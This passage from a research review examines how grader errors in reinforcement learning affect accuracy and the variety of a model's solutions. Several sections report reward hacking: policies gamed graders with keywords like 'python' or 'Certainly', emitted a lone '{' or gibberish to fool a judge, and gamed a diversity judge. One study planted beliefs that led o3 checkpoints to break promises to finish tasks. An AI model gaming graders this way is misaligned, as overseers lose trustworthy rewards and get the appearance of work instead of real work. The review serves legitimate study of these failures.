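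With J at 0.3 in both cases, wrong rejections did less damage than wrong acceptances. Rad and colleagues connect this to their late-training formulas, but those formulas predict better results with the grader that makes no wrong rejections. Their equation for early training explains the result better. When only 12.8% of responses are correct, a grader that mostly rejects produces rewards with a small standard deviation, and dividing by that small deviation makes the updates larger. The equation then predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast under the wrong rejections as under the wrong acceptances.

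### Losses in short runs

The prediction of full recovery also assumes that training has no KL penalty. With one, Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both show that the policy settles at a lower accuracy when the grader makes random errors, and more training does not close the gap. If the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(J/b), where b is the strength of the penalty. For example, if b is 0.1 and the model initially solves a problem 10% of the time, its accuracy ends at 99.96% with a perfect grader (J = 1) and at 94% when J is 0.5.

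El Mansouri and colleagues measured larger losses than this in small models. They trained for ten passes through the data with five rollouts per problem, and randomly changed some verdicts from correct to incorrect and others from incorrect to correct. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy without errors | FPR 10%, FNR 20% | FPR 30%, FNR 40% |
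|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The KL penalty is probably not the reason. Its strength was only 0.01, at which even a J of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 10¹³, so in theory every policy in the table should have ended close to 100% on its training problems. The limited number of steps, the small groups and the absence of clipping are more likely causes.

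In a shorter experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring standard clipping raised accuracy under noisy grading by 5.7 to 6.8 points. The comparison had no run with a faultless grader, so clipping may have reduced the harm from grading errors or improved training in general. The main results also come from a single random seed, which could explain why Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with more grading errors.

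El Mansouri and colleagues also trained models with two existing reward models as graders. In a calibration test, AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.59. The other reward model rejected 32% of correct answers and accepted 22% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.46. By the theory of random errors, AceMath-7B-RM should have been the better grader, but Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% on GSM8K with it, compared with 64.0% with the other. Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly worse with AceMath-7B-RM.

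A reward model that mostly errs by rejecting correct answers can therefore lower final accuracy considerably, at least in a run of this length. J may have been a poor guide because the reward models' errors were not random. The calibration test could also have been unrepresentative, since the researchers made its incorrect answers by altering correct ones, whereas the policy makes its own kinds of mistakes.

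### When noise does little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 rollouts per group. In the main experiment, they inverted every test result in some groups, so that passes became failures and vice versa. Late in training, the average test score on 90 other problems was 89.0% without inversions. It stayed within one point when they inverted up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. These are averages over three to six runs, and at 20% the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

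Noise that inverts every verdict in a group is easy to average out. Inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if its probability is q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one. Training also repeated each problem more than 30 times, with new errors each time, so correct verdicts usually outnumbered inverted ones. Errors that affected rollouts separately lowered scores more. At an error rate of 10%, they reduced the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting whole groups reduced it only to 89.1%.

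Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-negative and false-positive rates between 5% and 50%, with one run for each. With a false-negative rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the best score was 89.6%, almost the same as with error-free grading. In this experiment, however, a wrong rejection marked every response in the group as a failure, so the rewards were all equal and the group normally had no effect on the policy. A correct response was hardly ever penalized because the grader rejected it and accepted another in the same group, so the high score doesn't show that wrong rejections are harmless in general.

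The grid therefore shows mainly that the model could do without half of its training groups when it saw the same problems many times. It also cannot show whether false negatives are worse than false positives. Turning every result into a pass removes the signal just as turning every result into a failure does, and Plesner and colleagues prove that swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged. (A separate penalty for leaving out the code block complicates this slightly, and it gave the model something to learn even when the test results carried no information.)

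### Errors that a policy can avoid

Most graders tend to repeat their mistakes, so random noise simulates them poorly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it on every rollout. Similarly, a checker that cannot match "0.5" to "1/2" will reject that correct answer every time.

Egashira and colleagues studied such repeated errors in a task where they could control them exactly. A program generated sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so no question appeared twice. Training lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. The researchers then tested the models on 500 new questions.

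| What the grader got wrong | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers containing `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected correct answers without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
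| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

As described earlier, the models avoided the rule against their usual formatting symbol by changing their format, which delayed their learning, but they caught up. OLMo lost only half a point under this rule, but 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers at random. Changing format does not prevent random rejections. Even when all four answers to a question are correct, the random grader accepts some and rejects others seven times out of eight, so training continues to discourage correct answers.

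The rule against English answers caused a longer delay because the models had to find a way around it before their arithmetic could improve. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector.

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of wrong rejections as a delay, a description that fits their Qwen results better than their OLMo results. Two of the OLMo runs ended about 9 and 13 points below the result with a faultless grader. More training might have closed these gaps, but the researchers did not test this. When they repeated the main experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, they had the resources for only 250 steps, and the delayed runs ended further behind.

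### Why wrong acceptances do more damage

If a grader's only mistakes are wrong rejections, every response that earns a reward is correct. An incorrect response can never score above its group's average, so training never directly reinforces it. If the grader also accepts incorrect responses, training can reinforce them, and the keyword experiments show how harmful this can be.

A model that began its answers with "Certainly" got full reward whether or not the sum was right. It still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy levelled off because the reward gave no incentive to improve. When the grader rewarded the word "python", the models wrote what looked like a Python program followed by an invented output, and almost completely stopped getting the sums right. Tolerating near misses also removed the incentive to improve, because after about 50 steps the grader accepted nearly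 every answer.

The number of errors a grader made at the start did not predict how much it harmed the models' final accuracy. In one comparison, some graders accepted near misses only if they were too high, and others only if they were too low. These graders made fewer mistakes at first than a grader that accepted both, but the models trained with them ended up less accurate, probably because they were rewarded for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

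*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) supports the same ranking of errors in training where a model produces its own rewards. At the same total amount of error, rewards with mostly false positives did much more harm than rewards with mostly false negatives.

Wrong rejections can still make another fault worse. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", and had the grader reject any response that met both conditions. This only delayed Qwen, because its Chinese answers did not contain the keyword. OLMo collapsed completely, although the keyword rule alone had only made its accuracy level off.

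### When no accepted answer is within reach

The evidence from these experiments that wrong rejections only slow training applies only where the policy can easily find another form that the grader accepts. Both models could already write without the formatting symbol, and Qwen already knew Chinese. Suppose instead that the only accepted form appears in one of every 1,000 responses, and 20% of those are correct. With 256 rollouts per step, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy would receive a reward about once every 20 steps. If the form appeared once in a million responses, the full run of 128,000 rollouts would probably contain no reward.

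Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that if the grader rejects every answer in some domain, training on that domain teaches the policy nothing. The same applies to single problems, and an average error rate can hide this. A grader that rejects 20% of correct responses might do so at random on every problem, so J is 0.8 on each. Or it might reject every correct response to a fifth of the problems, perhaps because their reference answers are in a notation it cannot parse, and make no errors on the rest. J is then 0 on that fifth and 1 on the other problems. Random-noise theory predicts that the policy eventually learns every problem in the first case. In the second, it can improve on the rejected fifth only through skills it learns from other problems.

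Real errors lie somewhere between these cases, like the wrong rejections in Xu and colleagues' training runs, which clustered on certain problems.

The arithmetic experiments also do not show what happens when a grader rejects a method, which can push a policy toward a less reliable one. Egashira and colleagues measured accuracy but did not track which methods the policy kept. A policy can lose one of two correct methods and still answer every question correctly, as in the two-style model described earlier.

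### Why studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that differences in the kind of error, the length of training and the use of a KL penalty explain most of the apparent contradictions between studies. One study they cite reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, replacing every reference answer with one of the model's own wrong answers lowered the average score across five tests by 9.8 points. These are quite different errors, because the second study's grader rejected the right answer and rewarded a mistake the model already tended to make.

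J also explains why a study can find no learning when half of all rewards are reversed, since both error rates are then 50% and J is zero. But it does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the study with reversed rewards when only 30% were reversed and J was still 0.4.

Some evidence in the survey suggests that wrong rejections do more than cause delay. It reports that a real answer checker's mistakes slowed the models Xu and colleagues trained and left them two to three points lower at the end. In a study by Cai and colleagues, the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats, much as in the arithmetic experiments. The model scored 20.4, compared with 31.2 when the algorithm corrected for the errors. That model evidently did not avoid the rejections as easily as Qwen and OLMo did, at least within the training it received.

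The evidence also depends heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

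Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved the Qwen model. Clipping may strengthen the model's existing habit of code-like reasoning. The model may also have seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Others argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that strong models from other families can also improve with random rewards.

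Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement from them. A Qwen model that does well with a bad grader may therefore be showing abilities it already had, and a study needs a run with random rewards to rule this out. Rad and colleagues included one, and their Qwen model gained only 0.6 points. Egashira and colleagues used newly generated problems, which the models could not have memorised, but the choice of model still mattered. Randomly rejecting half of all correct answers lowered Qwen's score by 1.5 points and OLMo's by 13.5, so testing only Qwen would have made the errors seem almost harmless.

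## Do wrong rejections make a model's solutions more alike?

In theory, wrong rejections can make a model's solutions more alike, but I found no experiment that tests this directly. Reinforcement learning reduces variety even when the grader makes no mistakes, so a loss of variety does not show that a grader is biased.

### What each measure of variety misses

A model can lose a method without losing accuracy, so many researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At k = 256 it shows whether the model can still reach a right answer, even by a method it rarely uses. But pass@k doesn't count methods, so a model with one reliable method per problem gets a perfect score. A large k also makes it more likely that a lucky guess will count as a solution.

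Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, usually over the possible next tokens. It takes little computation, but *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that entropy also rises when a model spreads its probability over wrong answers, which vastly outnumber right ones.

Measures that compare the text of correct solutions have a different weakness. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that light rewording could make two solutions with the same method score as less similar than two solutions with different methods. Correct solutions to the same problem also shared much of their vocabulary (a median of 61%), regardless of method.

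The most direct measure is the number of distinct methods among a model's correct responses, but someone has to decide when two methods differ. Lee and colleagues had people label 80 pairs of solutions, and two annotators agreed on 80% of them. A GPT-5.2 judge matched the final labels on 85%, and disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids judges by using problems whose valid solutions a program can tell apart, such as different ways to colour a graph. This measure is exact, but it counts different answers rather than different lines of reasoning.

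The number of correct methods a model produces also depends on its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and splits its correct responses evenly between two methods. Another is right 90% of the time but uses the first method for 95% of its correct responses. In eight attempts, the first model produces an average of 0.67 distinct correct methods and the second 1.31, although the second model's correct responses are much less varied. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use the chance that two correct responses use different methods, which is 50% for the first model and 9.5% for the second.

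Even this measure barely changes when a model loses a rare method. If the second model dropped its 5% method, the figure would fall by only 9.5 points. *EliteReplay* (2026) describes a measure better suited to detecting such losses, the share of the original model's correct strategies that the trained model can still produce.

All of these measures except ordinary entropy and text comparison depend on a grader to decide which responses are correct. If the evaluation uses the same biased grader as the training, it will exclude the rejected style both before and after training, so the results will not show that the style has disappeared.

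### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's solutions?

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

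Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the school problems that each model rarely solved. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lower entropy explains only part of the gap. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the original's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

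Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied teaches a model to find its existing solutions more reliably but does not add new ones. Others dispute this as a general claim. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point. *Random Policy Valuation Is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with its method, ROVER, found strategies absent from the original model and had a higher pass@256. A fall in pass@k, though common, is therefore avoidable.

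The dispute is mostly about which problems a model can solve, but studies have also begun to examine whether it keeps several ways of solving the same problem. Lee and colleagues trained two models on competition mathematics and counted the methods among 16 correct answers to each problem. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) did the same with 32 correct answers to each of 27 problems. Both studies fixed the number of correct answers, which kept a gain in accuracy from looking like a gain in variety.

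| Study and model | What the researchers counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | methods among 16 correct answers | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | methods among 16 correct answers | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Qwen3-4B | methods among 32 correct answers | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Python problems, out of 128, solved in more than one way | 73 | as few as 22 |

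The declines in the first three rows are modest, partly because the models used only about two methods per problem before training. The rows also leave out the hardest problems, because they cover only those that the models solve often enough to supply 16 or 32 correct answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model's pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4% while its number of methods fell, so a model with a good pass@k may still have lost methods.

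d'Aliberti and colleagues tested three training algorithms on five kinds of problem, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Current commercial models also repeat themselves a great deal on these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all of 1,024 attempts, but its eight attempts at each graph contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. That cannot be put down to reinforcement learning, since there was no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

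A model can lose a method because it no longer tries it or because it no longer finishes it correctly. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separates the two using a number game in which a program can list every valid solution, sorted by first step. The title suggests that the model mainly fails to start the method. If so, some "lost" methods may still work when a prompt supplies the first step.

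### Rewards narrow, penalties mostly don't

GRPO makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and either change could be reducing variety. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct responses, each given a reward of +1, and another learned only from incorrect responses, each given a reward of −1.

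| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on rewards raised accuracy but lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points, and the model already did worse than the untrained one with only four attempts. Training only on penalties gave almost the same accuracy as GRPO and did not lower pass@256. The MATH results are stronger evidence than those from the AIME, which has just 30 questions, so its pass@256 figures differ by only a few problems. Entropy also dropped quickly with rewards only, stayed close to its original level with penalties only, and ended between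 the two with GRPO.

The effect varies by model. With Qwen3-4B, GRPO and training with penalties alone both reached about 94% on the first attempt and 98% within 64 attempts, while training with rewards alone did not improve the model. Zhu and colleagues also include a Llama model in the published version. They did not count solution methods in either version, so the loss of variety is an inference from pass@k and entropy.

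Their explanation starts with a single token. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and samples the first. If the response earns a reward, the first token's score (the number from which the model computes its probability) rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other two scores fall in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Rewarding one good continuation therefore lowers the scores of the others, including any that would also have led to a right answer. A penalty lowers the sampled token's score and raises the others. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, but rewards continue after it has mastered the problem.

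Penalties' benefit to variety depends on their falling on wrong responses, so wrong rejections can still reduce variety. Suppose the 10% token starts an unusual but correct method, the 60% token starts the usual method, and the 30% token starts a mistake. If the grader wrongly rejects the unusual method, the score of its first token falls by 0.09, while the score of the usual method's token rises by 0.06 and that of the mistake by 0.03. The usual method gains most because it was already the most likely. If the grader keeps rejecting the unusual method, the penalties continue until the model stops using it.

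### Narrowing with a perfect grader

The experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues are the clearest evidence that variety can fall without grading errors. Their checker runs or recalculates each solution and rewards all valid ones equally. In graph colouring, for example, training still concentrated the model's answers on a few valid colourings.

They attribute this to self-reinforcement, the effect described earlier in which a common correct solution becomes more likely relative to a rare one, although both earn the same reward. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two parts of this process: selection bias, in which likely solutions are sampled more often, and reinforcement bias, in which they also receive disproportionately large updates.

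When a grader rejects an uncommon style, self-reinforcement and wrong rejections both make that style rarer, and researchers cannot tell from the final model how much each contributed. They can separate the two effects when the grader rejects a common style. Self-reinforcement should make that style more common, so if it declines while a rarer one spreads, the grader is the likely cause.

This happened when the models trained by Egashira and colleagues stopped using their usual formatting symbol. Wrong rejections can therefore overcome self-reinforcement and determine which format remains. This does not show that wrong rejections reduce the number of formats a model uses, because the model may have replaced one format with another.

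A weaker bias might go unnoticed. In the earlier example based on the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, 40% of responses were correct and in the common style, 10% were correct and in the rare style, and the rest were wrong. The grader would have to reject about 54% of the common style's correct answers before the rare style gained on it. Below that threshold, the common style would still gain on the rare one through self-reinforcement, despite the bias. This calculation ignores the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the threshold in a real run would be different.

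No experiment found so far varies how often a grader rejects one correct style and then measures the variety of the trained model's solutions. Egashira and colleagues varied the style but measured accuracy and error rates. Fu and colleagues added random wrong rejections, which do not target a style, and measured pass@32. Under GRPO, rejecting 10% of correct responses lowered pass@32 from 70.1% to 69.3%. This small drop could reflect lower accuracy as easily as lower variety.

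The checker built by d'Aliberti and colleagues would allow a proper test, because it already identifies which valid solution a response contains. One model could train with a checker that wrongly rejects one of those solutions half the time, a second with the same number of wrong rejections spread evenly over all valid solutions, and a third with no errors. Any extra loss of the targeted solution in the first model would be the effect of the bias.

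### Raters, judges and the form of the penalty

Other explanations concern graders that learn from or imitate human judgement. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that people who rate responses tend to prefer familiar text, so a reward model trained on their choices favours typical answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that judges and reward models match human ratings less well when responses are about equally good but people's tastes differ. Such a grader may rank a good answer well below an equally good one.

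Even a slight grading bias toward familiar text can make a model's solutions much more alike. Suppose the reward for a response is its quality plus a · log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and a is the strength of the bias. Under a KL penalty of strength b, the earlier formula for the best policy gives equally good responses probabilities proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + a/b). If a and b are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so starting odds of 4 to 1 between two equally good answers become 16 to 1. The less familiar answer's share falls from 20% to about 6%, even though the grader rejects no response outright.

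| Cause | Graders it affects | Correct style that loses ground |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcement | all, including perfect ones | the less common one |
| Wrong rejections | any that reject one style more than another | the rejected one, even if it was common |
| Raters' taste for familiar text | reward models trained on human choices | the less familiar one |
| Misranking of equally good answers | judges and reward models | whichever one the grader underrates |

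The last cause is close to a wrong rejection. If a judge gives one good answer 0.6 and the rest of the group 0.9, it has not rejected the first answer, but GRPO will still penalise that answer. Neither of the last two causes can explain the narrowing in ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues' problem set, because no reward model or judge was involved.

The training algorithm can also make solutions more alike. The usual KL penalty averages over responses the trained policy writes, so a style the policy no longer uses adds little to it. Forward KL averages over the starting model's responses instead, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing any of them approaches zero. In an experiment in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with forward KL produced several solution styles, while the usual penalty produced only one.

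Comparing models with people does not separate these causes either. Yang and colleagues found 217 strategies in human solutions to 80 problems, and between 110 and 184 in the solutions from each of four leading models. But the human solutions came from many people, and the gap could have arisen at any stage of a model's training.

### Does the model learn what graders like?

A model might avoid a style because it expects a grader to dislike it, not only because the algorithm has made particular responses less likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a compact way of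 building lists in Python, while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' code measures how far the model follows the grader, and it tended to grow during reinforcement learning. It stayed comparatively small when the documents gave opposing preferences to two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test in which the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which graders reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both ways of building a list are correct, so a model's beliefs about what graders prefer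 can affect which of two equally good styles it uses. But the researchers planted these beliefs, and the experiment does not show that models form them from wrong rejections.

### Why a reward for variety cannot rescue a rejected style

Several methods try to preserve variety by paying more for unusual responses. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *DRA-GRPO*, the reward r becomes

r / (1 + S)

where S is the total similarity of the response to the others in its group, as measured by a small language model. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 54.8% to 56.7%, and from 56.0% to 58.2% when combined with Dr. GRPO. These are scores for single attempts, so they do not show whether the model kept more methods.

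Suppose five of six correct responses are almost identical, with a similarity of 1 to each other, and the sixth is unusual, with a similarity of 0.2 to each of the rest. S is 4.2 for each common response and 1 for the unusual one, so their rewards are 0.19 and 0.5. The unusual response gets an advantage of +2.24. If the grader rejects it, r is zero, so its reward is also zero and its advantage becomes −2.24, the same as without the bonus.

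A bonus can offset a moderate bias against an unusual style, at least while the style is rare enough to earn it, but it does nothing if the grader always rejects the style. In this example, the unusual style earns 0.5 when accepted, so its average reward stays above 0.19 until the grader rejects about 62% of the solutions written in it.

ROVER has the same limit, although it works quite differently. It estimates how often each possible next token would lead to a right answer if the model chose every later token at random, and then favours tokens with higher estimates. He and colleagues illustrate this with three-letter sequences of A, B, C and D, of which only ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA earn a reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled on ACD, while ROVER found all four. Each first letter has a value of 1/16, because one of its 16 possible continuations succeeds. But if a grader wrongly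 rejected DBA, the value of starting with D would be zero, the same as for a dead end. With reliable grading, ROVER solved 22.6% of problems from three competition sets at the first attempt and 72.0% within 256 attempts, 8.2 and 16.8 points above the best of the other methods. It also scored 20.5% higher on variety.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives more credit to correct solutions that use uncommon strategies. It measures success by the share of known human methods that a model reproduces in a given number of attempts. On AIME problems, the model with ordinary training used only standard strategies, while the model trained with the new method also used less common ones, such as a similar-triangles argument involving a line called a symmedian. The ordinary model did not score higher on any problem.

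Variety is difficult to reward even with a reliable grader, because the policy may learn to make solutions look different without changing the method. Lee and colleagues tested DIVER, which rewards differences in wording or in equations. With the wording reward, variety in wording rose late in training, but 81% of that gain came from solutions that used the same method. The smaller model trained with this reward ended at 1.52 methods per problem, compared with 1.79 under plain GRPO.

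Lee and colleagues then rewarded distinct methods directly, using a Qwen model to judge which solutions differed. The number of methods fell by 18% during training according to the Qwen judge, but by 38%, to 1.43, according to a GPT judge not used in training. The policy had learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge classified as different.

d'Aliberti and colleagues had more success with a method that pays no bonus. Re:Max stores one correct example of each solution the model discovers and regularly trains on all of them equally, so a rare solution gets as much practice as a common one. Compared with Dr. GRPO, it raised pass@8 by 90% and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions for a small model. But it stores only solutions that the checker accepts. A solution the checker always rejects never enters the store, and the ordinary training continues to penalise it.

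The entropy bonus proposed by Fu and colleagues also applies only to accepted responses. This restriction is meant to keep the model from earning credit for varied mistakes, but it also withholds the bonus from correct responses that the grader rejects.

A KL penalty does not depend on the grader's verdict, so it can keep a rejected style from disappearing, as in the earlier two-style example. But it also preserves the starting model's mistakes. When d'Aliberti and colleagues used a KL penalty to match the variety of Re:Max, the model solved fewer problems on average. Yue and colleagues found that pass@128 ended much lower with a very weak KL penalty than without one.

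## How can wrong rejections be reduced, and at what cost?

The best-tested remedy is to have a second grader recheck only the responses the first one rejects. In two studies, this raised average mathematics scores by 2 to 3 points and made training 6% to 26% slower. But a grader that accepts more correct answers usually also accepts more wrong ones, and a policy can learn to exploit those. No study has yet shown that any remedy keeps an unusual method from disappearing.

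### The case for strict graders

The main argument for a strict grader is that a policy can learn to exploit wrong acceptances, which makes them more dangerous than wrong rejections. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, randomly rejecting half of all correct answers lowered accuracy by at most 13.5 points, while rewarding the word "python" eliminated almost all of it.

Replacing an answer checker with a judge may not reduce wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and accepted no wrong answers, while the judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. They also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

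Researchers give conflicting advice about how strict graders should be. Plesner and colleagues recommend putting precision first, and Rad and colleagues recommend maximising Youden's index, J. Suppose one grader rejects 30% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, and another rejects 5% of correct responses and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The strict grader has perfect precision but a J of only 0.7. The lenient one has a J of 0.9, and if half of the responses are correct, its precision is 95%. The lenient grader is probably better if its wrong acceptances are random. But it could be much worse if the wrong responses it accepts all share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, and its precision and J would be the same in both cases.

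### Three graders compared in training

Huang and colleagues tested this trade-off by training Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems with three graders. One was the answer checker Math-Verify. The other two were hybrids, in which a judge with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked whatever Math-Verify rejected. The judge was a general reasoning model in one hybrid and the same model fine-tuned to grade answers in the other. The table gives the best average score on six mathematics tests.

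| Grader during training | Average score | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | – |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | no |
| Math-Verify, then the general judge | 57.3 | no |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | yes, from about step 450 |

Adding the general judge to Math-Verify gained 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. Training longer with Math-Verify alone did not close the gap. On general science questions, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct responses, the combination led by 3.6 points.

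Before training began, the fine-tuned judge graded better than the general judge. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, compared with 49% for the general judge, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But after about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned judge, the policy's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses did not. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted, and the policy's real accuracy eventually collapsed.

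Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of judges. Fine-tuning had made their judge easier to fool with some of them. For example, misleading opening sentences worked 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. The general judge also accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of cases, although the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the trick, in which case the same hybrid might fail with a stronger policy. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but not always. The fakes succeeded 1.2% of the time on average against Qwen2.5-72B and 12.0% against a version specialised in mathematics.

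Judges that give a verdict without written reasoning resisted fake answers much better. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the fakes in the main categories. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a fake answer more chances to influence the judge. When they trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the judge, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. However, Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, replacing Math-Verify with xVerify raised a trained model's score by only 0.8 points, even though xVerify is far more accurate.

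### A second opinion on rejections only

Both hybrids recheck only rejected responses, which saves computation and means the judge can't introduce new wrong rejections. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to do this rechecking. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". They fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct, including real rejections and variants written by a larger model. TinyV adds about 6% to the training time, while a version that reasoned before answering was too slow to use in training.

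The table compares models trained with the answer checker Prime Verifier alone and with TinyV as a backup.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone → with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone → with TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% → 68.7% | 62.7% → 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% → 73.4% | 79.8% → 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% → 43.4% | 48.2% → 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% → 32.4% | 38.0% → 37.0% |
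| **Average** | **51.8% → 54.5%** | **57.2% → 60.0%** |

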